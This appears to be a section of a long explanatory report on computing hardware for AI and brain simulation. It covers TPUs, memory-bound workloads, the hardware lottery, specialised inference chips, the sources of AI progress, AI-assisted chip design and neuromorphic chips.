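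The grid is efficient only if many inputs follow one another. Multiplying *k* inputs by an N × N matrix takes 2N + k ticks. With N = 256, a single input takes 513 ticks, and the multipliers do useful work only 0.2% of the time. A batch of 1,000 inputs takes 1,512 ticks, and the multipliers do useful work 66% of the time.

#### Shorter numbers

The first TPU also saved energy by using 8-bit whole numbers, which have only 256 possible values. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move.

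Neural networks tolerate the rounding well. Patel and Singh describe a method that stores each weight of a large language model in three or four bits with very little loss of accuracy. The values passing between layers are harder to store in so few bits, because in large models a few of them are about 100 times bigger than the rest. Suppose most values lie between −1 and 1 but one is 100. To cover the range from −100 to 100 with whole numbers from −127 to 127, each step must be about 0.8, so everything between −0.39 and 0.39 rounds to zero. One solution is to keep the few large values at higher precision and store the others in fewer bits.

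A brain simulation can use shorter numbers too, but it gains less from them if it spends most of its time waiting for scattered data.

#### What the first TPU gained

Jouppi and colleagues tested the chip on six networks that represented 95% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres. On average it was 15 to 30 times as fast as a CPU or GPU of its time, and it performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Its advantage over the GPU ranged from none to a factor of 60, depending on the network.

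The GPU, an Nvidia K80, had no matrix circuits. It also runs faster with large batches, but Google's services needed answers within a few milliseconds, which left little time to collect them. With a 7-millisecond limit in one test, the K80 ran at only 37% of the speed it could reach with larger batches. The comparison therefore overstates the advantage a custom chip would have over a GPU today.

### Operations per byte

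Whether a chip can use its full speed depends on how much arithmetic a program does with each byte it fetches from memory. Engineers call this ratio arithmetic intensity:

I = operations / bytes moved

A chip that can perform *P* operations a second and move *M* bytes a second cannot go faster than the smaller of two limits:

speed ≤ min(P, M × I)

The limits are equal when I = P/M. Below this break-even value, the arithmetic units have to wait for data.

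Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. In 16-bit numbers, each matrix takes 2 × 4,096² bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 101 million bytes. The intensity is therefore about 1,365 operations per byte. Multiplying one such matrix by a single column of 4,096 numbers takes only 2 × 4,096² operations but still requires reading the whole matrix, so the intensity is about 1 operation per byte.

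An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second and read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, so its break-even is about 300 operations per byte. Multiplying two matrices can use all of its computing capacity, but multiplying a matrix by one column uses only about 0.3%.

The same calculation gives a different break-even for the LX2, a 2026 processor used in LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that ran CerebroSim. Feng and colleagues give its memory speed as about 4 terabytes a second and its peak as about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second. That peak is for 64-bit numbers, which scientific programs often require and which take up four times as many bytes as 16-bit numbers.

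| | H100, 16-bit numbers | LX2, 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per second from memory | 3.35 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹² |
| Break-even, operations per byte | About 300 | About 15 |
| Matrix times matrix, operations per byte | 1,365 | 341 |
| Matrix times one column, operations per byte | 1 | 0.25 |
| Share of peak usable for one column | 0.3% | 1.7% |

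#### Language models meet the same limit

A language model processes a prompt quickly because it can handle all the tokens together as one large matrix. But it generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip must read all the weights for each one. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. For each token, an H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights but only 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can generate at most about 210 tokens a second for a single user, and faster arithmetic would make almost no difference.

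Companies get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each weight many times after reading it once. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a batch of about 350 columns is enough to reach the H100's break-even point. But batching doesn't help with the record the model keeps of each conversation, which it has to reread for every new token and can't share between users. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, Patel and Singh calculate that this record would take up 17 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, slightly more than the weights.

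The first TPU had a worse version of the same problem. To reach full speed, it needed to perform about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for each byte of weights it read, while the K80 needed only 9. (The TPU's figure is 2,700 operations if multiplications and additions count separately, as they do for the H100.) One convolutional network reused its weights so often that it ran at 93% of the TPU's peak speed. A network of a type then common in language processing ran at 3%. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that memory four times as fast would have made the chip three times as fast on average, while a larger grid of multipliers would have slowed it down slightly.

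The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, after ten years a program limited only by arithmetic would run about 240 times as fast, one limited by memory about 10 times, and one limited by the links about 5 times. Better chips therefore speed up programs that can reuse their data by far the most.

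### Why spikes suit these chips badly

Part of a brain simulation suits a GPU. Every neuron in a simple model follows the same equation, so the chip can update thousands of them at once. Computing the currents between neurons also resembles matrix multiplication, because each current is a sum of synaptic strengths multiplied by incoming spikes.

But a matrix circuit would spend nearly all its time multiplying by zero, because almost all the numbers in that matrix are zero. A human brain's 86 billion neurons form 7.4 × 10²¹ ordered pairs, and only about one pair in 74 million has a synapse. Most of the spike values are zero too. If neurons fire once a second on average and the simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, only one neuron in 10,000 fires in any step.

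Programmers therefore store only the synapses that exist and look them up when a neuron fires. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but leaves little arithmetic per byte read. Suppose a program reads 12 bytes for each synapse, for its target, strength and delay, and then does one addition. The intensity is about 0.08 operations per byte, enough to use roughly half a percent of the LX2's peak. In practice the share would be lower, because the target neurons are scattered across memory and memory delivers data in blocks. A program that needs 4 bytes from a 64-byte block has to read the whole block.

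Spikes that reach a neuron at the same time can also be lost. If two processor cores both read the neuron's input as 5, and each adds 1 and writes back 6, one spike goes uncounted. Programs can prevent this by making one core wait for the other, but this is slow. In CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues avoided both the error and the waiting by assigning each neuron to a single thread, so that no other thread could change it.

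#### CerebroSim's 1%

CerebroSim is a network of simple spiking neurons, with as many neurons as a human brain. Its processes constantly send one another messages about which neurons have fired, and these messages average 357 bytes. Links between computers usually approach full speed only with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes. If a link needs 8-kilobyte packets, a 357-byte message would use about 4.4% of its capacity.

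Feng and colleagues reduced this waste by bundling messages heading in the same direction. They also used the time that spikes take to travel along axons. This delay averages 76 steps in their model, so the program can send many spikes while it is still calculating other things, as long as they arrive by the right step. These methods made the program 59% to 262% faster than with standard communication software.

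Even so, the full simulation sustained only 24.44 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), or 1.1% of the hardware's peak. It ran on 18,432 nodes, each with a peak of 120.6 trillion operations a second, for a total of 2,223 petaflop/s.

The 1% figure counts only arithmetic on decimal numbers, but the processors were also busy looking up addresses and regenerating synapses. Feng and colleagues even found a use for the LX2's matrix circuits, which were good at scrambling bits to produce random numbers. But a chip's advertised arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast it can simulate a brain.

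#### One square millimetre of cortex

Smaller simulations allow a fairer comparison between types of hardware. In 2014 researchers published a model of the roughly 100,000 neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex, and it became a standard test. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collected the results. Ten seconds of simulated activity produces about 2.5 million spikes, or only about 25 per 0.1-millisecond step, and each spike reaches about 3,900 synapses.

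| Hardware | Year | Seconds per simulated second | Microjoules per spike arriving at a synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 servers, each with two Intel CPUs | 2018 | 2.47 | 9.9 |
| One Nvidia V100 GPU | 2018 | 1.84 | 0.47 |
| One server with two AMD CPUs | 2022 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

GPUs clearly help. A single gaming card now runs the circuit almost four times as fast as real time, whereas the first programs needed several minutes for each simulated second. But the card is about 2.5 times as fast as the AMD server, though it uses less than a quarter of the energy. That is a modest speedup for a chip whose main strength is arithmetic, and part of it comes from newer manufacturing. Software matters about as much as the choice of chip. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting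 parts of NEST, a widely used simulation program, cut the simulation time for this circuit by 60% on the same CPUs.

The fastest result, twenty times real time, came from FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. GPUs have trouble going that fast because starting each task on them takes time. The program behind the RTX 4090 result starts four small tasks on the GPU for every 100 microseconds of simulated time. Each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the four take at least 10, which would limit the simulation to about ten times real time even if the arithmetic were instant.

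Communication also slows larger models. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues simulated 32 patches of a macaque monkey's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons, on 32 V100 GPUs. Each simulated second took about 15 seconds. One V100 had taken under two seconds to simulate a second of the standard single patch, but with a different program, so the comparison is rough. Golosio and colleagues identify the exchange of spikes between computers as the main bottleneck in large simulations of this kind, and adding GPUs doesn't remove it.

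The standard circuit also has fixed connections. Senk and colleagues warn that learning would slow any such model, because the program would have to keep updating the strengths of individual synapses.

#### Changing the model to fit the chip

AI developers also benefit from being able to redesign a network to suit the hardware. When the record of each conversation became too large, they made groups of a model's internal components share parts of it. Partly for this reason, the record for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights is a quarter the size of the slightly smaller Llama 2 model's record for the same text.

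Developers of brain-inspired AI can also adapt their models to GPUs. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes language models that use a form of spikes. GPUs are poor at processing spikes spread over time, so the developers compressed the time steps into one. The models then ran on ordinary GPUs, but without the energy savings that sparse spikes could bring on suitable chips.

Someone emulating a brain has much less freedom. They can choose a simpler equation for the neurons or a better way to store the synapses, but they cannot make the wiring more regular, because they are trying to copy it. CerebroSim could save memory by generating its connections from random numbers, but a simulation of a real connectome would have to store them.

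### How GPUs changed AI research

Most of the ideas behind modern neural networks are much older than the chips that made them successful. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces early versions of backpropagation to the 1960s and calls the period that followed neural networks' "lost decades". CPUs carried out instructions largely one at a time and could fetch only a little data at once, so training a network with many layers took far too long. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there were too few buyers to pay for improved versions. Sales to video-game players eventually paid for the development of graphics cards, which suited neural networks well, and in the 2000s a few researchers began to train networks on them.

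In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a network later called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct category for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a result that convinced the field. The team had trained the network on two gaming GPUs in less than a week. Neither card had enough memory for the whole network, so they designed it as two halves that exchanged data only at certain layers.

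According to Hooker, Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Networks with more layers soon followed, and by the middle of the decade the best error rate in the ImageNet contest was about 3.5%.

GPUs also influenced which kinds of network researchers preferred. Language programs had mostly used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, so a GPU has to finish each word before starting the next. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes all the words of a training text at once. Patel and Singh credit this change with making training possible on an unprecedented scale. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that a design which trains efficiently attracts money and better software, which make it more efficient still, and that people may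 come to think it was bound to win.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker calls this effect the hardware lottery. A research idea wins when it succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks struggled for decades, then succeeded once hardware and software that suited them became available.

Capsule networks may be a more recent example of an approach held back by hardware. They were designed to improve image recognition by representing how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on CPUs, but Hooker reports that their performance drops sharply on GPUs and TPUs, because their unusual operations don't reduce neatly to large matrix multiplications. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same could happen to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token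 by token. As chipmakers tailor chips more closely to transformers, other approaches become more expensive to try.

This weakens one part of the case for shortcuts. If today's networks won partly because they suited graphics cards, their success doesn't prove that they are the best way to build intelligence. Someone who judged neural networks by their results in 1995 would have dismissed them, and people could now make the same mistake about methods closer to the brain. Hooker notes that brains learn through local changes and keep old skills while learning new ones, which is difficult with current networks. A learning algorithm with those strengths might look unpromising today only because it runs slowly on graphics cards.

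Better hardware would help brain simulation much less than some other routes, because brain simulation mainly lacks data. Even if every laboratory received a free machine that could run 86 billion spiking neurons in real time, researchers would still lack a human wiring map, the properties of each cell and the rules by which its synapses change. The hardware lottery, in which an idea's success depends on whether it suits the available chips, is most likely to hold back shortcuts that those chips run poorly.

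The origin of the hardware advantage also matters less if the question is which route will reach AGI first. An AGI has to run on chips that people can make and afford, so being easy to run is a real advantage even if it began as an accident of the games industry. *The Giant Hippocampus* argues similarly that the hardware lottery helped transformers to dominate, but that this doesn't mean they are without scientific value or that the alternatives were better.

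*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence chip design as well as being limited by it. Google built the first TPU, for example, because speech recognition with neural networks already worked and was about to become very expensive. But it is mainly proven methods that get new chips, and researchers with a promising idea but no customers have to use chips designed for something else. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million to develop, which is worthwhile only if the chip's intended use will last more than three years.

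Hooker was less successful in predicting where current methods would stall. In the 2020 essay, Hooker pointed to falling returns from larger networks and compared enlarging them to building "a ladder to the moon". Networks of the same broad type have since learned to prove major theorems. A better method might exist that never got suitable hardware, but Hooker admits that such claims are hard to test, since nobody knows how capsule networks would have done with ten years of chips designed for them. Spiking networks are easier to judge because companies and universities have built chips for them.

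## How much can more specialised chips add?

Designers can make a chip faster and more efficient at one task by removing whatever the task doesn't need. The first TPU could run neural networks but not train them. Newer chips are more specialised, and the most extreme one runs only a single language model. Greater specialisation brings a larger gain on the intended task, but also a greater risk that the task will change before the chip is ready.

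### What each chip gives up

GPUs give up the least flexibility of the specialised chips. In 2024 Etched, a Californian chip startup, estimated that only about 3% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100 multiply matrices. The chip has 528 Tensor Cores with 512 multipliers each, and each multiplier takes about 10,000 transistors, so the multipliers use about 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors. The estimate is reasonable, but it exaggerates the waste, because many of the other transistors store or move data, and every fast chip needs some of those.

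Custom training chips leave out the graphics circuits and much of the general-purpose control circuitry. Google's eighth generation of TPUs, announced in April 2026, has one chip for training, the 8t, and another for running finished models, the 8i. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says that a group of 9,600 training chips can perform 1.21 × 10²⁰ operations a second, nearly three times as many as the previous generation's. The 8i has 384 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, three times as much as before, and Google says its performance per dollar is 80% higher. Vahdat also says this memory can hold everything a model is actively using. But for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, 384 megabytes would hold the record of only about 2,900 tokens of conversation, so the claim must depend on spreading the work over many chips.

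Amazon's equivalent, Trainium3, came out in December 2025. Amazon says the chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. According to the news aggregator daily.dev, Amazon is pairing it with chips from Cerebras to run models faster.

Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole. Willison (2024) describes the result as 57 times the size of an H100, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of fast on-chip memory, enough to hold a small language model. Willison measured 1,833 tokens a second on the company's chatbot. Large models need many wafers. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which would need 12 wafers even at four bits each. VentureBeat reported a speed of 981 tokens a second for that model in May 2026.

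Groq's chip, the LPU, has less memory than a GPU, but that memory is much faster. Nvidia, which now sells the chip, lists 500 megabytes of on-chip memory that can supply 150 terabytes a second. That is about 45 times the speed of an H100's memory, with 1/160 of the capacity. Software plans every movement of data in advance, so the chip needs few circuits for scheduling work. Nvidia put the third generation into full production in August 2026, in racks of 256 that work alongside GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and the LPUs generate the answer. In a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the system produced 3,400 tokens a second from Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, while handling 100,000 tokens of context. Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest rival.

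Etched originally planned a chip that could run only transformers, and admitted that if another design replaced the transformer, "our chips will be useless". It claimed that a server with eight of the chips would replace 160 H100s. That comparison assumed prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128, so 94% of the tokens were in the prompts, which chips can process efficiently in bulk. AI agents that write out long chains of reasoning are a much less favourable case.

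Etched has since retreated from this plan. Its chips now support a variety of model designs, and it delivered its first rack in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). The Next Web's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street* reports Etched's claim that its chips can run Mamba, which is not a transformer. The rack went to the trading firm Jane Street, which says in Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) that it is "pleased with the early results". But Jane Street is also an investor, and the announcement gives no measured speed.

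#### A model made of silicon

Taalas, a Toronto startup, wires a model's weights into the chip, which gives up almost all flexibility. Its first product, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* gives its speed as 17,000 tokens a second for one user, at a tenth of the power of existing systems. To match that speed, a chip with ordinary memory would have to read 16 gigabytes of weights 17,000 times a second, which would take the combined memory bandwidth of 81 H100s. HC1 doesn't have to read the weights from memory because each one is part of the circuit that uses it.

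HC1's owner can make small adjustments to the model, but replacing it requires a new chip. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change, which takes about two months. That is fast for a chip, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a chip made for the first would have arrived at about the same time as the second. HC1 also stores weights in only three or six bits, and Bajic, who co-founded Taalas, concedes that this makes the answers somewhat worse than on a GPU. The next Taalas design is for models of about 20 billion weights, so a trillion-weight model would need about 50 chips. Wired-in models make the most sense for jobs that an older, smaller model already does well enough.

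In August 2026 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced that it would buy Taalas and combine its technology with GPUs (AMD, 2026). The purchase closed in November at about $2.9 billion, almost half of it conditional, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, still expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run new models.

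Published speeds for Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough comparison of several of these companies' chips. The Cerebras and Groq figures come from The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, and the GPU figure follows from Taalas's claim that its chip is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. The Groq figure is for an older chip than the one Nvidia now sells.

| Chip | What it can run | What its designers removed | Tokens per second for one user |
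|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 GPU | Any highly parallel program | Little | About 230 |
| Google TPU 8t and 8i, Amazon Trainium3 | Most neural networks | Graphics and much general control | – |
| Cerebras wafer | Most neural networks | The gaps between chips, and most use of separate memory | About 2,000 |
| Groq LPU | Finished models | Separate memory for weights, and scheduling circuits | About 600 |
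| Etched | Finished models of several designs | Undisclosed | – |
| Taalas HC1 | One model | The ability to load another model | About 17,000 |

The speeds in the table are for a single user. A GPU serving hundreds of people at once produces far more tokens in total, so the table overstates how much money a company would save by switching to specialised chips.

### Better chips, more chips or better algorithms?

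AI's computing power has grown more from adding chips than from improving them. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computing used in training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the rise in peak chip speed that Zanichelli and colleagues report accounts for only a factor of 1.7 a year. The remaining factor of 2.9 must come from using more chips, training for longer and keeping the chips busier.

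Algorithms have improved too. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combining these rates gives a rough breakdown, in which each factor's share is proportional to its logarithm because the gains multiply.

| Source of progress | Gain per year | Share |
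|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.7-fold | 21% |
| More chips, longer training and better use of them | 2.9-fold | 40% |
| Better algorithms | 2.8-fold | 39% |
| Total | 14-fold | 100% |

Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which would put faster chips' share between 17% and 25%. The periods don't match exactly, and peak speed overstates what chips deliver in practice. Even so, faster chips probably contribute the least of the three.

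*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, disputes that algorithms have improved steadily. Earlier work implied that they became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed individual improvements from small networks and measured how much worse the networks performed. Those improvements, together with estimates for others the team hadn't tested, explained a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of recurrent network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. Part of that gain therefore depends on having large machines, so the evidence doesn't support separating the three sources as clearly as the table does.

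At the recent rate of 14-fold a year, a one-off tenfold improvement in chips equals about ten months of progress, assuming it applies to training as well as to running finished models. Part of the improvement would apply to training, which includes the same kind of computation as running a model (ServeTheHome, 2026). Reinforcement learning also requires models to generate enormous numbers of attempts.

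### The limit on any speedup

Faster chips reduce only the time spent waiting for computation. If that time is a share *p* of the total and chips make the computation *s* times as fast, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), the same formula as for AI agents in research. With p = 0.5 and s = 10, the speedup is 1.8-fold. An AI agent that spends 60% of its time generating tokens and 40% waiting for programs to run would also finish 1.8 times as fast on a chip that generates tokens four times as fast.

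The share *p* differs greatly between the routes to AGI. If agents take over most of the human work in AI research, experiments will account for more of what remains. At *p* = 0.9, a tenfold faster chip would make research 5.3 times as fast. Most of the work in brain emulation is recording activity and mapping tissue. If computing were 10% of the work, the same chip would make the whole project only 1.1 times as fast. Both shares are illustrative.

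The formula assumes that the workload stays the same. In practice, people also use cheaper computing to train larger models or let a model try a problem 100 times, so the benefit can exceed the calculated speedup.

### Why chips improve more slowly than their makers hope

Memory and the links between chips have sped up more slowly than arithmetic, and Google's new training chip continues the pattern. It can perform 1.26 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on four-bit numbers and read 6.5 terabytes a second from memory. To stay fully busy, it must perform about 970 operations for each number it reads, compared with about 600 for an H100 using 16-bit numbers. Using shorter numbers made reading them much faster, but arithmetic sped up even more.

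Chips also take years to develop. Vahdat says that Google has to predict what customers will need when a chip is ready, and that it began planning for today's demand several years ago. Etched took three years to deliver its first rack, and in that time it abandoned its original idea of a chip for one architecture. This is good evidence that such chips are risky, even though the transformer still dominates.

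A specialised chip is more likely to recover its development cost if it serves a kind of computing that is already popular. In 2024, Etched put the cost of a chip project at $50–100 million. It pointed out that if running a model costs $10 billion, a chip that saves 1% can pay for itself. If brain modellers worldwide spent $10 million a year on computing, a chip that halved their costs would save $5 million a year and take 10 to 20 years to repay its development.

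Vahdat says that electricity, as well as the supply of chips, now limits what data centres can do. According to Google, the new TPUs perform up to twice as many operations per watt as the previous generation, so a site with a fixed power supply could at most double its output by replacing every chip.

### Are the gains running out?

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, whose 2015 comparison of brains and networks had predicted slow progress, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that computing is a physical process and that moving data always takes time and energy. In Dettmers's view, GPUs stopped making large gains in performance for their price around 2018, and designers have since relied on one-time improvements such as matrix circuits, faster memory and shorter numbers. Dettmers expected only another year or two of worthwhile scaling, because steady progress in AI requires exponentially more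 resources.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* that developers waste much of the hardware they already have. Some recent training runs used only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, while earlier ones had reached 50%. Fu also noted that the models available at any time are trained on chips installed a year or more earlier, so the effects of newer and larger data centres had not yet appeared.

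Developments in 2026 support much of Dettmers's account of the hardware. Google's nearly threefold gain comes from comparing 4-bit arithmetic on its new chips with 8-bit arithmetic on the old ones. If the new chips run half as fast with 8-bit numbers, as is typical, the like-for-like gain is only about 1.4-fold. Designers have already shortened numbers from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4, and could halve the length at most twice more. Even that may be hard, since Taalas tried three-bit weights, lost some quality, and chose four bits for its next chip. Etched made a similar complaint in 2024, writing that GPUs "haven't gotten better, they've gotten bigger".

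The gains from specialisation also run out, because once a designer has wired the weights into the chip, there is little flexibility left to give up. Fu's point about waste has the same weakness, since raising use from 20% to 50% of peak speed gives a 2.5-fold gain only once.

But Dettmers's conclusion about AI doesn't follow from slower chips alone, because faster chips have probably been the smallest source of progress. AI's abilities also grew faster in 2026 than in the previous two years, by Epoch AI's index. And designers keep finding new one-off gains. Etched now says that its arithmetic circuits run at under half the usual voltage. The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage:

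E ∝ V²

Halving the voltage therefore cuts this energy to a quarter, but makes the transistors switch more slowly. The forecast of one or two more years runs to the end of 2027, so it could still be right, but there was no sign of a stall by December 2026.

### AI that helps design chips

If AI can improve the chips it runs on, those chips could lead to better AI, which could then design still better chips. In 2021 Google researchers published a reinforcement-learning program, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google has used it to help design several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. How much it helps is disputed. Researchers led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2023 that it did no better than older methods in their tests. Google replied that they had left out the advance training the program depends on.

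Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which language models propose and test improvements to programs, simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. It also sped up one component of the software that trains Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The speedup formula gives this result if the component accounted for about 5% of the original training time.

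Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) claims that AI agents are now making it far cheaper to start a new chip design. This is an analyst's opinion, but it is plausible, because much of chip design is writing and testing code, which agents do well. AI helps much less with manufacturing, which takes months in factories that take years to build. If design takes up half of a three-year project and AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the project still takes about 20 months. Cheaper design would matter most for chips with few customers, such as those for unusual algorithms or brain simulation.

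### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip imitates spiking neurons in its circuits. It stores each neuron's synapses in memory beside the circuit that updates the neuron, and does most of its work only when a spike arrives. Its power use therefore depends mainly on how many spikes reach synapses:

power = synapses × spikes per second × energy per arriving spike

The brain runs on 20 watts and has 10¹⁴ synapses that each receive one spike a second, so it uses at most 0.2 picojoules per arriving spike. The Nvidia RTX 4090 used 0.074 microjoules per arriving spike in the standard simulation of a square millimetre of cortex, about 370,000 times as much. At that rate, simulating a whole human brain in real time would take 7.4 megawatts, not counting the power for communication between chips.

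SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, uses large numbers of small, low-power processors with a network built for sending spikes. Its designers intended it to run in real time, but Senk and colleagues report that its first simulation of the same piece of cortex, in 2018, ran 20 times slower than real time. A year later, better software on the same type of hardware reached real time, using 0.6 microjoules per arriving spike. The RTX 4090 now uses about an eighth of that energy and runs almost four times as fast.

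The comparison is unfair to SpiNNaker's design, though. Its processors are made with a 130-nanometre process, while the GPU is made with a much newer 5-nanometre one. Senk and colleagues find that specialised hardware runs faster than one would expect from ordinary chips of a similar manufacturing generation. GPUs win partly because their sales pay for the latest factories.

#### Newer machines

Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in 2024, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel says it can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses while using at most 2.6 kilowatts. About 75 such machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but it would take about 780 to hold 100 trillion synapses. Those 780 machines would use up to about 2 megawatts, which a large data centre could easily supply, so power would be a much smaller problem than the lack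 of a wiring map.

A wiring map of the fruit fly brain already exists, and in 2025 Felix Wang and colleagues at Sandia fitted a simulation of the whole brain onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. It ran far faster than on an ordinary computer, and the advantage was greatest when few neurons were firing. This is the strongest case for neuromorphic chips as tools for neuroscience, though the extra speed does not make the simulation more accurate.

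SpiNNaker2, developed mainly in Dresden, has 152 processor cores on each chip and uses a newer manufacturing process. Sandia has a machine with about 175,000 of these cores, and the machine's maker says it can simulate at least 150 million neurons. SpiNNaker2 chips also have circuits for ordinary neural networks, so they can run models that combine those networks with spiking neurons.

#### Language models

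Results on language models are still small. In 2023 Khaleelulla Khan Nazeer and colleagues ran a language model on a SpiNNaker2 chip. The model was a network whose units send signals only when their values are high enough. It matched the accuracy of an older type of recurrent network, which transformers had overtaken years before.

Steven Abreu and colleagues got further in 2025 with a model of 370 million weights on Loihi 2, using a design that avoids ordinary matrix multiplication. In preliminary results, it produced up to three times as many tokens a second as a transformer on a small Nvidia GPU for portable devices, and used half the energy. A trillion-weight model is about 2,700 times as large, and nobody has shown that the advantage would hold at that size.

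Neuromorphic chips save energy when most of a network is inactive, but in an ordinary language model most units in use do some work for every token. It is easier to copy the way the brain keeps memory next to computation. Cerebras, Groq and Taalas all do something similar without spikes, and their chips already run much larger models than neuromorphic chips do.

### Does AGI need the brain's efficiency?

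Byrnes doubts that neuromorphic chips matter for AGI, because electricity is cheap compared with wages. A computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on the minimum wage. Such a computer would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $16 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

This calculation leaves out the chips, which cost far more than the electricity. An H100 uses about 0.7 kilowatts, or 6 cents of electricity an hour, but costs about $2 an hour to rent. For $16 an hour, a company could rent eight, which use 280 times as much power as a brain. So there is much less room for inefficiency than Byrnes's figure suggests, mainly because of the price of the chips. A neuromorphic chip that saved only electricity would hardly change the cost. Energy efficiency would matter more if power stayed scarce, because a one-gigawatt site could run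 only 5,000 AI workers at 200 kilowatts each.

Another reason for doubt, according to Byrnes, is that evolution had to build intelligence from slow, spiking cells, whereas engineers can also use fast processors that carry out long sequences of steps. Spikes may be a limitation that the brain's algorithms work around. Byrnes expects the first custom chip for a human-level, brain-like algorithm to be an ordinary digital design, and gives a spiking design less than a 10% chance.

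Robots are the best counterexample, because they have to carry their power supply. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run a 200-kilowatt computer for 36 seconds, or eight H100s for about 20 minutes, with nothing left to move the robot. A robot that had to think like a person without a network connection would need much more efficient chips, whether or not they used spikes. Most robots could instead send difficult decisions to a data centre by radio and keep only fast reactions, such as balance, on board. Neuromorphic chips may turn out to be good at those reactions, which don't require AGI.
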